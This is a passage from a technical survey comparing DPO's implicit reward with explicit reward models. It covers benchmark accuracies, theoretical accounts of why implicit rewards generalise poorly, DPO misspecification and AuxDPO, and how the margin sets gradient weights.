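| Zephyr 7B beta | Implicit | 95.3% | 62.7% | 61.0% | 77.9% | 52.2% |
| Starling-RM 34B | Explicit | 96.9% | 57.2% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 71.4% |
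| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | Explicit | 96.9% | 76.8% | 92.2% | 97.3% | 74.3% |

The DPO models did fairly well in the main sections and matched the best explicit reward models on Chat. On Prior Sets, their accuracy was close to chance, about 20 points below the leading explicit reward models. Even the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model scored only 51.6% on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data and 45.4% on Stanford Human Preferences.

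Training data are a likelier explanation for most of this gap than an inability of DPO to learn ordinary human preferences. Some explicit models on the leaderboard had trained on the older datasets, but this can't account for the whole gap, since Lambert and colleagues point out that the Starling models had not. With Gemma 2B, where both kinds of reward were trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs, the gap was only 1 or 2 points, rather than 20. The implicit reward scored 56.8% on HH-RLHF and the explicit model 58.0%. On the human-rated summaries, the scores were 60.6% and 62.5%. Neither kind transferred well from GPT-4's preferences to those of people.

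Lambert and colleagues also scored 14 DPO models by ranking accuracy, which leaves out the reference model. Every model's average was lower than with the implicit reward, by 4.5 to 18 points. Tulu 2 DPO 13B fell from 78.8% to 62.9%. Safety scores dropped most, by 49 points for one model, while Reasoning scores mostly held steady or rose slightly. Three Qwen chat models gained 25 to 36 points on Chat but lost about 30 on Chat Hard and almost as much on Safety. A policy's implicit reward can therefore rank pairs fairly well even when its raw probabilities rank them poorly, which agrees with the low ranking accuracies reported for DPO-trained models elsewhere.

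### RM-Bench

One benchmark, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), does include a comparison on shared training data, and the result favours DPO. Its wrong answers are designed to be hard to spot. For chat, maths and code, GPT-4o wrote both the right and wrong answers. In one pair, both answers describe Schrödinger's cat in the same words, except that the wrong one says it illustrates quantum entanglement instead of superposition.

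Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The benchmark compares every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one.

The shared-data comparison used 13-billion-parameter models from the Tulu 2.5 series, which includes a DPO model and an explicit reward model for each of several preference datasets.

| Training data | Implicit reward, with reference model | Explicit reward model | Policy's probabilities alone |
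|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1% | 60.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 59.9% | 56.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 58.8% | 54.1% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 57.5% | 52.2% | 47.8% |

With the reference model, DPO's implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit reward model on all four datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. Without the reference model, it was less accurate on all four, by 3.3 to 9.5 points, and two of the models scored below chance.

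Liu and colleagues attribute DPO's lead to the reference model and cite the drop as support. The drop shows that the log-ratio is the right quantity to use, which is unsurprising because DPO trains it, but doesn't explain why the log-ratio should beat an explicit model. With about 1,300 prompts and one model per dataset, the 2-point lead on HH-RLHF could be noise. The leads of around 5 points are harder to dismiss, and so is the fact that DPO leads in all four results.

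Across all the models tested, explicit reward models still scored highest. The best, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 63.8% for Tulu 2 DPO 13B. The two models have different base models and training data, so their scores don't contradict the shared-data result.

### RMGAP

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models respond to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then four versions of the prompt, each making a different answer the most suitable. Each version also has two paraphrases. In one task, a user needs a terse, formal definition of armed robbery for legal documents, and another needs a chatty explanation for a safety workshop with teenagers.

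The DPO version of Tulu 3 8B chose the right answer in 55.4% of pairs. An explicit reward model built on the same backbone scored 62.7%, and the leading explicit model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 70.0%. When the models had to pick the best of all four answers, where chance is 25%, they scored 31.1%, 39.3% and 49.2%. The only other DPO model in the test, Zephyr 7B, did slightly worse than Tulu on both measures.

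In this test, each of the four answers is right for only one of the four versions of the prompt. A model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the answers in the same order would get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best answer exactly 25% of the time. The DPO models scored only a few points higher.

They were also about as stable as the leading Skywork model. Both gave the same ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt in 56–59% of cases, compared with 58% for Skywork, so unusually erratic scoring doesn't explain their low accuracy. Their implicit rewards seem to have depended mostly on the answers and only slightly on which style the user had asked for.

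Two DPO models provide limited evidence, and models that share a backbone may have been trained on different pairs. Language models also wrote both the prompts and the answers. Even so, comparing the two Tulu models, which differ by 7 points, is fairer than comparing Tulu with Skywork, which differ by 15.

### Why the results differ

The three comparisons that trained both kinds of reward on the same data disagree about which generalises better, perhaps partly because of the choice of training data. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the explicit model's lead on other datasets was smallest after training on Chatbot Arena and largest after training on HH-RLHF, for all three base models. RM-Bench shows the same order, with DPO doing best relative to the explicit model after training on Arena and worst after HH-RLHF.

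Lin and colleagues also scored their Gemma 2B models on RewardBench, where the more accurate reward depended on the training data. After training on Arena, the implicit reward averaged 60.1% and the explicit reward model 56.3%. The explicit model led by 69.4% to 63.8% after UltraFeedback and by 68.5% to 61.6% after HH-RLHF. The paper's abstract reports a mean drop of 3% and a maximum of 7%. The maximum may come from the 6.9-point gap after HH-RLHF, since no gap in the averages over other datasets exceeds 4.9 points. It isn't clear why Arena gave a different result. Training data also can't be the full explanation, because after HH-RLHF the explicit reward was more accurate on one benchmark and the implicit reward on the other.

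A mismatched reference model can also make a DPO model look worse than it is. Lambert and colleagues found that some developers don't say which checkpoint they started from, so benchmark authors may have to work it out. When the researchers deliberately used a similar but wrong reference model, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. A released DPO model that scores near chance may therefore have been paired with the wrong checkpoint.

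β probably matters less, because it affects accuracy only through its influence on training. In the settings search on Gemma 7B, raising β from 0.03 to 0.1 changed held-out accuracy by between −1.3 and +1.0 points, with no consistent direction.

DPO's accuracy ranged from 78.1% to 80.5% depending on β, learning rate and number of passes. That 2.4-point difference is nearly as large as the average gap between the two kinds of reward on new datasets, so a small difference between two studies could easily come from tuning. Lin and colleagues chose their settings to maximise accuracy on UltraFeedback alone. Developers who release a DPO chat model usually care about the text it writes, so the settings they choose may not be the best for judging answers.

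The difficulty of the pairs affects absolute accuracy much more. RewardBench's easiest Chat pairs compare responses from GPT-4 Turbo with those from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. For some older human-labelled test sets, Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling at 60–70%, because raters disagree. Difficulty can also vary within a single dataset. On the summary data, the explicit 1B model's accuracy ranged from 51% on one batch of validation pairs to 77% on another.

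The 6.9B model's accuracy also varied with the raters' recorded confidence. It was about 80% for pairs rated 1, fell to 58–59% for ratings of 4 and 6, and rose to 77% for ratings of 9. This pattern is nearly symmetrical and no pair has a rating of 5, which suggests that the scale runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other. If so, the model was more accurate when the rater had a clear preference. Huang and colleagues instead take 1 to mean very low confidence and find the high accuracy there puzzling.

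Length and formatting can shift accuracy by tens of points. On RM-Bench, Tulu 2 DPO 13B got 87% of pairs right when the better answer was more elaborate, but only 38% when the worse answer was. Explicit reward models have the same weakness, with 89% and 47% for the leading Skywork model. However, SOLAR 10.7B, another DPO-trained model, leaned towards the plainer answer, scoring 58% and 69%.

In many preference datasets, the preferred answer tends to be longer, so a bias towards longer answers raises accuracy on them. RewardBench's designers tried to prevent this by keeping preferred answers about as long as the rejected ones, or shorter. Both DPO's implicit rewards and explicit reward models can have this bias, so it explains differences between test sets better than differences between the two kinds of reward.

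On balance, the evidence suggests that explicit reward models are a few points more accurate than implicit ones on new kinds of pairs when both are trained on the same data. Lin and colleagues and Huang and colleagues repeated their runs with several seeds and base models, while the RM-Bench comparison used one base model and a single run per dataset. This small gap may matter in practice, since Lin and colleagues got better policies when the explicit model labelled new training pairs. All of these comparisons date from 2024 and used models with at most 13 billion parameters, so the size of the gap in today's much larger models is uncertain.

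| Test pairs | Models | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model | Same training pairs? | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs, Lin and colleagues | Gemma 2B and 7B, Mistral 7B | 70.7–81.7% | 70.8–82.5% | Yes | 50% |
| Five other datasets, Lin and colleagues | Gemma 2B and 7B, Mistral 7B | 59.2–67.7% | 62.2–69.2% | Yes | 50% |
| Reddit summaries, Huang and colleagues | Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B | Lower at every size | 62.8–68.9% | Yes | 50% |
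| RewardBench overall, Lambert and colleagues | Tulu 2 DPO 70B; ArmoRM 8B | 76.1% | 89.0% | No | 50% |
| RewardBench Prior Sets, Lambert and colleagues | Tulu 2 DPO 70B; ArmoRM 8B | 52.8% | 74.3% | No | 50% |
| RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues | Tulu 2.5 13B | 57.5–62.1% | 52.2–60.1% | Yes | 50% |
| RMGAP pairs, Zhou and Li | Tulu 3 8B, both versions | 55.4% | 62.7% | Shared backbone | 50% |
| RMGAP pairs, Zhou and Li | Tulu 3 8B DPO; Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 55.4% | 70.0% | No | 50% |
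| RMGAP best of four, Zhou and Li | Tulu 3 8B, both versions | 31.1% | 39.3% | Shared backbone | 25% |

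## Why the implicit reward goes wrong

The rewards of an explicit reward model and a DPO-trained policy can generalise quite differently, even when the two share a starting model, training pairs and loss. One explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. Another is that the policy may be unable to represent the rewards behind the preferences.

### How one update changes an unseen answer's score

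In 2025, Razin and colleagues worked out how training on one preference pair changes the score of an answer outside that pair. They assume that training changes only the model's final layer, which converts hidden representations (the lists of numbers that encode the text so far) into a score or into token probabilities.

For an explicit reward model, the formula is short:

change in score = η · w · ⟨h(unseen), h(preferred) − h(rejected)⟩

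Here η is the learning rate, w is the gradient weight, and each h is the hidden representation of a prompt with a complete answer. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large when two representations follow a similar pattern. The unseen answer's score therefore rises if its representation is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected answer's. Wording affects the score only through the representation, which tends to encode meaning, so training on "yes" can raise the score of "absolutely".

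An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so its formula compares every token in the unseen answer with every token in the two training answers. Each comparison contributes the dot product of the two contexts (the representations of the text before each token) times a coefficient c:

c = [1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0] − p(unseen answer's token in the training context) − p(training token in the unseen answer's context) + overlap

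The overlap is the sum, over every token in the vocabulary, of the product of that token's probabilities in the two contexts. Comparisons with the preferred answer are added to a total, and comparisons with the rejected answer are subtracted from it. Multiplying this total by η · w · β² gives the change in the unseen answer's score, apart from terms that are negligible at small learning rates.

When the tokens match, c is positive. When they differ, it can be negative, especially if each token would have been plausible in the other's place. Suppose both contexts give "yes" and "sure" a 40% chance each and spread the other 20% thinly over many tokens. The overlap is then about 0.32. If the preferred training answer contains "yes", the coefficients are:

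- "yes" in the unseen answer: 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = +0.52
- "sure" in the unseen answer: 0 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = −0.48
- an out-of-place word with almost no probability: 0 − 0 − 0.4 + 0.32 = −0.08

Next-token probabilities must add up to 1, so making "yes" more likely makes other tokens less likely. Likely alternatives, which are often synonyms, lose more probability than an out-of-place word does. An update can therefore lower the score of an answer that means the same as the preferred one.

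### Unseen answers and unseen prompts

Razin and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified case. It assumes that:

- hidden representations stay fixed;
- every training answer is one token long;
- both kinds of model are capable of ranking every training pair correctly;
- the learning rate is below a stated limit, and the reference model is the policy's starting point.

Under these conditions, both kinds of model eventually rank every training pair correctly. But on single-token answers that never appeared in training, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50% at every training step, however good the hidden representations are. The explicit reward model can do much better because its final layer converges to the direction that separates preferred from rejected training answers by the widest gap. The model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that this direction does.

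The proof for the implicit reward relies on a language model's final layer having a separate row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. With one-token answers, an update changes only the rows for the preferred and rejected tokens. The rows for tokens outside the training answers never change, so the margin between two such tokens stays at zero. The accuracy is 50% because every test pair is a tie, which counts as half correct under the paper's definition.

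Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, reached a more encouraging conclusion from very similar equations. In their one-token analysis, a training pair affects a test pair's margin through the product of two factors. One is the similarity between the prompts' representations. The other depends on which answers the pairs share, and is 2 if they share both the preferred and the rejected token and 0 if all four tokens are different.

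They then assume that prompts fall into tight clusters, such as statements that a risk-averse person would or wouldn't make, and that all prompts in a cluster have the same preferred and rejected answers. With enough examples per cluster, DPO very probably ranks the answers correctly for most new prompts from the same clusters. The simplified bound on the error rate is

2KQ² · exp(−Q^(1/4) / 6)

where K is the number of concepts, each with two clusters, and Q is the number of training examples per cluster. Even with one concept, this bound falls below 100% only when Q exceeds five billion. The paper also has a tighter bound, but the simplified one is no guide to accuracy on real datasets.

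Their experiment with Llama 2 7B is more informative about practice. They trained the model, updating all its parameters, to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements reflecting different personas. Margins grew on both training and new statements, but more slowly as the number of personas rose from 1 to 16.

The two theorems are compatible. If a test pair shares no tokens with any training pair, Im and Li's second factor is always 0, so the margin never changes, as Razin and colleagues found. DPO can apply what it learns about familiar answers to new prompts, but under these assumptions it learns nothing about unfamiliar answers. Real answers are usually in between, since they are new as a whole but consist mostly of common tokens.

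### Tests with reworded answers

To test the effect of wording, Razin and colleagues trained four models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 80 prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers always expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. There were only four preferred and four rejected answers, all written by hand.

With the original answers, explicit and implicit rewards were both 100% accurate, even on new prompts. With paraphrases, the explicit reward models stayed at 100%, while the implicit rewards fell to 2.2% on training prompts and 1.9% on new ones. Changing the learning rate or β made little difference.

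An accuracy of 2% is much worse than the ties that the theorem predicts, so the model must have learned something that made the implicit reward rank the wrong answers higher. The first word of each answer may explain this. Two of the four rejected training answers began with "My judgement", and both agreeing paraphrases began with "My response would be". The disagreeing paraphrases began with "I lean toward", and no training answer began with "I". A model that had learned to make "My" less likely as an opening word would therefore rank nearly every paraphrased pair wrongly. This supports the claim that implicit rewards depend on wording, but the 2% figure also partly reflects the choice of paraphrases, and others might have given a much higher score.

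The same team also ran tests on ordinary preference data, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with each kind of reward, using three random seeds. They then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning.

| Test pairs | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model | Implicit minus explicit |
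|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original answers | 64.6% | 75.2% | −10.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 57.9% | 68.7% | −10.8 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 61.6% | 64.5% | −2.9 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 61.2% | 66.2% | −5.0 |
| RewardBench maths | 73.7% | 51.3% | +22.4 |
| RewardMATH | 59.3% | 59.4% | −0.1 |
| RewardBench code | 83.0% | 75.4% | +7.6 |

On average, the implicit reward was less accurate on reworded and translated answers (60.2% against 66.5%) but more accurate on maths and code (72.0% against 62.1%). Razin and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward generalises worse to new wording, but as well or better to new subjects.

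The UltraFeedback results don't fully support the first half of that conclusion. Paraphrasing lowered the implicit reward's accuracy by 6.7 points and the explicit model's by 6.5. Translation lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 9 to 11 points but the implicit reward's by only 3. If dependence on wording fully explained the implicit reward's errors, it should have lost more accuracy than the explicit model in both tests. The implicit reward started closer to 50% and so had less room to fall, but its 61.6% accuracy in French is still well above chance, although French answers share few words with English ones. Something other than matching words must have carried over from English, perhaps length or formatting.

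Razin and colleagues point out that ordinary test answers also differ in wording from the training answers, so most of the drop in the implicit reward's accuracy caused by new wording may already have occurred on the original test set. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test with these data.

The result is clearer in their second set of runs, which trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect maths solutions. Both kinds of reward scored 97% on held-out pairs. On RewardBench's maths pairs, the explicit reward models scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards only 51.5%. Both sets cover maths, but their solutions are written differently. However, the RewardBench pairs are a single test set of 200, and they may differ from RewardMATH in other ways.

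The evidence that the implicit reward does better on new subjects also comes from a few results. After UltraFeedback training, most of its advantage came from RewardBench maths, where the explicit models were close to guessing, and it had no advantage on RewardMATH. Its lead on code is more consistent, since it reappeared after maths training (74.0% against 60.4%). Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work.

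Lin and colleagues had found implicit and explicit rewards about equally accurate on held-out pairs, with the explicit model ahead on other datasets. The newer held-out results may differ from theirs because of the amount of training data. The explicit models' 75.2% on UltraFeedback is only slightly below the earlier 77.5–82.5%, but the implicit rewards' 64.6% is about 10 points below the lowest earlier figure. If an implicit reward learns mainly about the words it has seen, 2,000 pairs may cover too few of them. Nobody tested this directly, and the base models and settings also differed. The results on other datasets are easier to reconcile, because the earlier tests used chat answers and summaries. Moving between such datasets may be more like a change of wording than a switch to maths or code.

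Razin and colleagues also tested some simpler explanations on Llama 3.1 8B. The overall pattern was the same when explicit reward models averaged the representations of every token, instead of using only the one at the end of the answer as they normally do. Huang and colleagues had suggested that using only the final representation might help explicit models. The pattern also held for implicit rewards without a reference model, so the reference model isn't the source of the problem.

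They also trained language models to judge an answer by replying "Yes" or "No", using the probability of "Yes" as the score. These models' accuracy was 71.4% on the original UltraFeedback answers and 66.6% on the reworded and translated ones, much closer to the results for explicit reward models than to those for implicit rewards. The problem therefore seems to come from using the probabilities of the answer's own tokens as the score, rather than from using token probabilities in general.

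Implicit rewards may be even less reliable when developers use them to score unfinished answers, such as the first few steps of a maths solution. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) warns of a mismatch between this use and training, which fits only the total score of the complete answer. Many different sets of token scores add up to the same total, so the partial scores can be wrong even when the total is correct.

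### Whether generating is harder than judging

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, an abstract from the ICML machine learning conference, offers a rival explanation for the implicit reward's weaker generalisation. Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, and an explicit reward model only has to judge answers, whereas DPO trains a model that also writes them. The abstract adds that fitting the DPO loss takes a larger model.

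Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about policies in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They ask why training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning gives better results than training directly on the preference data, even though passing the data through a reward model can only lose information. The explanation they find best supported is that a reward model is relatively simple to learn, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple reward models.

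Razin and colleagues tested whether a model must learn to generate correct answers before its implicit reward can distinguish them from incorrect ones. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method quickly finds a valid one in every large network. They trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 networks of 10 points, each with one valid and one invalid route, and tested it on 200 more.

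The implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%. But when the researchers sampled one route per network from the same policy, none was valid, even for the training networks.

They also prove that this is possible for any task with correct and incorrect answers. Their proof constructs a policy by multiplying the reference model's probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β), then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Every correct answer then has an implicit reward that is δ higher than that of every incorrect one. But if correct answers started with a total probability of one in a billion and δ equals β, that total rises to less than three in a billion, so the policy still almost never writes a correct answer. The guarantee that the total stays low is less useful for large margins, because with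 β at 0.01, the value in their experiments, a margin of 1 allows the probability to grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰.

These results rule out the strong claim that judging well with an implicit reward requires being able to generate, but they don't show that DPO's loss is equally easy to fit on every task. The cycle task may also have been fairly easy to judge. The researchers' recipe produces networks with an average of about 17 of the 45 possible connections, so if the invalid routes were random orderings, a typical one would use about six connections that don't exist.

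Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating responses may explain why DPO policies do worse than RLHF policies, so their results don't contradict Swamy and colleagues. They disagree with using the same idea to explain reward accuracy.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* proposes a fix that fits the wording explanation at least as well. The fix removes the softmax from the implicit reward. The softmax turns a model's raw token scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Without it, only the matching-token term would remain in the formula for c. Training on "yes" would no longer lower the score of "sure", but it wouldn't raise that score either if the hidden representations stayed fixed.

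### Rewards that the policy cannot express

The implicit reward can also go wrong because no setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the true rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* analyses this problem for unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Among all the implicit rewards that the policy can express, DPO selects the one that minimises the following quantity, summed over pairs of answers:

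n · KL(true preference probability ‖ predicted preference probability)

Here n is the number of times those two answers are compared in the data. DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards the policy can express, and the pair counts determine which point in that set is closest. If the policy can express the true reward, every term is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO fits common comparisons better than rare ones.

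In the earlier three-answer example, the best, middle and worst answers have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives these answers probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. All three are equally likely at the start, when θ is zero. The policy can't make both of the better answers more likely relative to the worst one, because changing θ to raise either lowers the other.

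| Comparison | True reward difference | Implicit reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| Best over middle | 1 | −2βθ |
| Best over worst | 2 | −βθ |
| Middle over worst | 1 | βθ |

Comparisons involving the best answer push θ down, which is the right direction, while comparisons between the middle and worst answers push it up. If all three comparisons are equally common, θ falls. If middle-against-worst comparisons make up more than about 65% of the data, with the rest split evenly, θ rises and DPO makes the best answer less likely. With β at 1, the resulting policies are:

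| Policy | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, comparisons equally common | 48% | 21% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, 90% middle against worst | 16% | 54% | 30% | 1.87 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 66% | 9% | 25% | 2.42 |

In the third row, the margin has the right sign for 90% of the comparisons in the data, but the policy is worse than it was before training. High reward accuracy on data like the training set therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy, because the errors may be in rare comparisons that involve the best answer.

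The calculation assumes unlimited data and an exact minimum, so neither noisy sampling nor poor optimisation causes this failure. The starting policy gives all three answers the same probability, so lack of coverage doesn't cause it either. The last row shows that the same one-parameter policy could have improved. This failure also differs from the better-known one in which the probabilities of both answers fall while the margin grows.

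Limited capacity was probably not the problem in Razin and colleagues' experiments, where the implicit rewards ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly. It is more likely to matter when developers train only a small part of a model, as they often do to save memory.

### A proposed repair

The same paper proposes AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the score of each training answer. Without restrictions, the corrections could fit all the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only corrections that, when β is large, would leave the policy RLHF produces almost unchanged.

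In the three-answer example, the corrections to the best and middle answers must be equal. The policy can't represent the advantage that both answers have over the worst one, but the corrections can account for it. This leaves θ free to fit the difference between the best and middle answers. With β at 1, θ becomes −0.5 however often each comparison appears, and the best answer's probability rises to 51%.

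*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* compares DPO with AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One measure was accuracy, or how often the policy gave the preferred answer the higher probability, on RewardBench 2 and on pairs made from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. AuxDPO did better than DPO in all 12 comparisons. After training on UltraFeedback, the smallest model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 8% relative to its starting value with DPO but rose by 18% with AuxDPO.

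AuxDPO also improved generated answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO raised accuracy in all 10 subjects that the paper lists, while DPO lowered it in 5, including history and law.

It is harder to tell whether AuxDPO works for the reason the theory gives. The theory permits only corrections that cancel out when weighted by the reference model's gradients for the training answers. A large model has far more parameters than there are training answers, so those gradients will usually be linearly independent. The corrections then cancel exactly only if they are all zero, which would make AuxDPO the same as DPO. For large models, the implementation instead penalises failures to cancel and prevents the corrections from shrinking to zero, so it uses corrections that the theory would usually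 forbid.

Experiments that varied how much of each model was trainable give the theory some support. AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when only the network's last block or a small add-on was trained, the settings where limited capacity should matter most. But it also outperformed DPO when every parameter was trained, so part of its benefit may have another cause.

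## How the margin sets the size of each training step

A wrong margin affects training as well as ranking, because DPO uses the margin to scale each pair's update. Write m for a pair's reward margin. The loss is −log σ(m), and its slope with respect to m is −σ(−m). The margin is β times the policy's log-probability gap, minus a constant from the frozen reference model, so the chain rule gives

gradient of the loss = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

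where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Lambert derives this line by line. The appendix of Rafailov and colleagues prints the margin with its sign reversed, which would give the largest weights to the pairs that are already right, but their main text has the correct formula.

Training moves against the gradient, so the term in brackets sets the direction of each step, toward a higher log-probability for the preferred answer and a lower one for the rejected answer. β is the same for every pair, and only the gradient weight, σ(−m), depends on the margin.

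| Reward margin m | Policy's gap minus reference's gap, at β = 0.1 | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −40 | 4.02 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 4 | +40 | 0.02 | 0.018 |

However wrong its margin is, a pair gets less than twice the weight it would have at m = 0, whereas a margin of 4 cuts that weight by a factor of 28. In practice, the weighting therefore does more to reduce the influence of pairs DPO has already learned than to increase the influence of pairs it gets wrong.

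The weight is never negative, so only swapping the labels, and not a wrong margin, can reverse a pair's update. A small enough step on one pair always raises that pair's margin unless the two gradients in the brackets are identical. The preferred answer's own probability may still fall if the gradients overlap strongly.

The size of a step depends on the lengths of the gradients in the brackets as well as on the margin. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that process images and text, warns that a large, noisy gradient from a rejected answer can still move the model noticeably when the weight is small.

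### How a wrong margin can still do harm

A few pairs with negative margins can dominate a training step. Suppose that 60 pairs in a batch of 64 have a margin of 4 and the other four have a margin of −4. Those four pairs supply 78% of the batch's total weight. This helps training if they are good examples that the model has yet to learn, but harms it if their labels are wrong.

The opposite error is to nearly stop training on a pair too soon. Once a pair's margin is large, its weight is close to zero, even if the policy still ranks the rejected answer higher because the reference model did.

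Pairs can also harm one another, because they all change the same parameters. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, write out how the log-probability gap of one pair, j, changes when a model trains on N pairs:

rate of change of gap j = (β/N) · sum over all pairs i of σ(−mᵢ) · ⟨gⱼ, gᵢ⟩

Here g is the bracketed term for each pair, and the dot product is negative when two pairs move the parameters in conflicting directions. Suppose pair A has a margin of 4, pair B has a margin of −4, and their g vectors have equal length. B's weight is about 55 times A's, so A's margin will fall if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is below about −0.018. A pair with a wrong margin can therefore undo some of what the model learned from another pair, even when the two conflict only slightly.

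The experimental evidence for this is less clear than the algebra. Xu and colleagues multiplied the rejected answer's term by a factor γ, where 1 is ordinary DPO, because their theory predicts that hard pairs dominate sooner when γ is larger. On 50 hard examples, average accuracy was 91% at γ = 0.25, 97% at 0.5 and 87% at 0.75. But ordinary DPO ranged from 82% to 98% across three random seeds, so noise could explain much of this pattern. Mistral 7B's accuracy did fall steadily, from 98% at γ = 0.25 to 83% at γ = 1. Changing γ also changes how hard training pushes down rejected answers, so these results are only indirect evidence about the weights.

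### Equal weights at the start

When training starts from the reference model, every margin is zero, so every pair has a weight of one half, whether or not the model ranks it correctly. The VPN pair, with its reference log-ratio of −457.6, starts with the same weight as a pair that the model already ranks correctly.

The first update is β/2 times the average of the bracketed terms. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* uses this fact in a simplified linear model of DPO, where the first update depends only on the average difference between the features of the preferred and rejected answers.

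The weights soon diverge, but a lower weight doesn't mean that the ranking is right. The pair worked through earlier has a margin of 0.3, which gives it a weight of 0.43, although its raw ranking is still wrong.

The starting weights are different if the reference is another model. Suppose the policy's log-probability gap is −20, so it favours the rejected answer, and β is 0.1. If the reference model's gap is −60, the pair starts with a margin of 4 and a weight of 0.018, so it barely affects training. If the reference model's gap is +20, the margin is −4 and the weight is 0.982. From the first step, these weights reflect how the two models differ, which may have little to do with whether the policy ranks the pair correctly.

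SimPO has no reference model, so its weights depend on the policy's own per-token ranking from the start. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) instead trains an explicit reward model first, then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a fixed factor. This factor is generally larger when the reward model's scores for the two answers are close. In tests on Reddit summaries with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method beat DPO and IPO, and it led the strongest baseline by about 5% at standard sampling temperatures.

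Some developers run DPO in rounds, and the weights then depend on whether they reset the reference model. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, study a method that samples new answers in each round and resets the reference to the current policy. Each reset returns every margin to zero. The method also reuses some pairs from earlier rounds, and these go back to a weight of one half even if the model has already learned them. Reusing them still seems to have helped, since removing them lowered the win rate by at least 6 percentage points, though in single runs. Tsai and colleagues contrast this method with a form of online DPO that keeps its original reference model, so margins can build up throughout training.

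### Training without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues describe the weight as a measure of how wrongly the implicit reward orders a pair. They report that a naive version of the method without this weight can make the language model degenerate.

Their evidence comes from a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones without weighting by margin. They print two of its summaries of Reddit posts, and each has a few relevant words and then repeats "when" dozens of times. They left this baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its answers were mostly meaningless, which they attribute to "unconstrained likelihood *minimization*".

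This supports part of their explanation. When the unweighted loss puts equal emphasis on both answers, its update points in exactly the same direction as DPO's first update, because every DPO weight starts at one half. Any difference must appear later, as DPO's weights change. The unweighted loss can always fall further by making rejected answers less likely, and its push never weakens, while DPO's push fades as the margin grows. The gibberish is therefore good evidence that the push needs to fade, but much weaker evidence that giving misordered pairs more weight than others helps training. Testing a version in which the weights of all pairs shrink together would separate the two effects.

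### IPO and margins that are too large

DPO's loss on a pair with a fixed label keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that this leads to overfitting. If 80% of people prefer an answer but the data contain a single vote, which favours it, the preference looks unanimous. The best fit to that vote gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less vulnerable because, in practice, explicit reward models underfit such data, which keeps the rewards finite.

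Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), gives every pair the same finite target:

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

Here h is the policy's log-probability gap minus the reference model's, and τ corresponds to β. If τ equals β, the target is a reward margin of 1/2, as Rho points out. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to training a classifier towards 62% confidence in the preferred answer instead of 100%.

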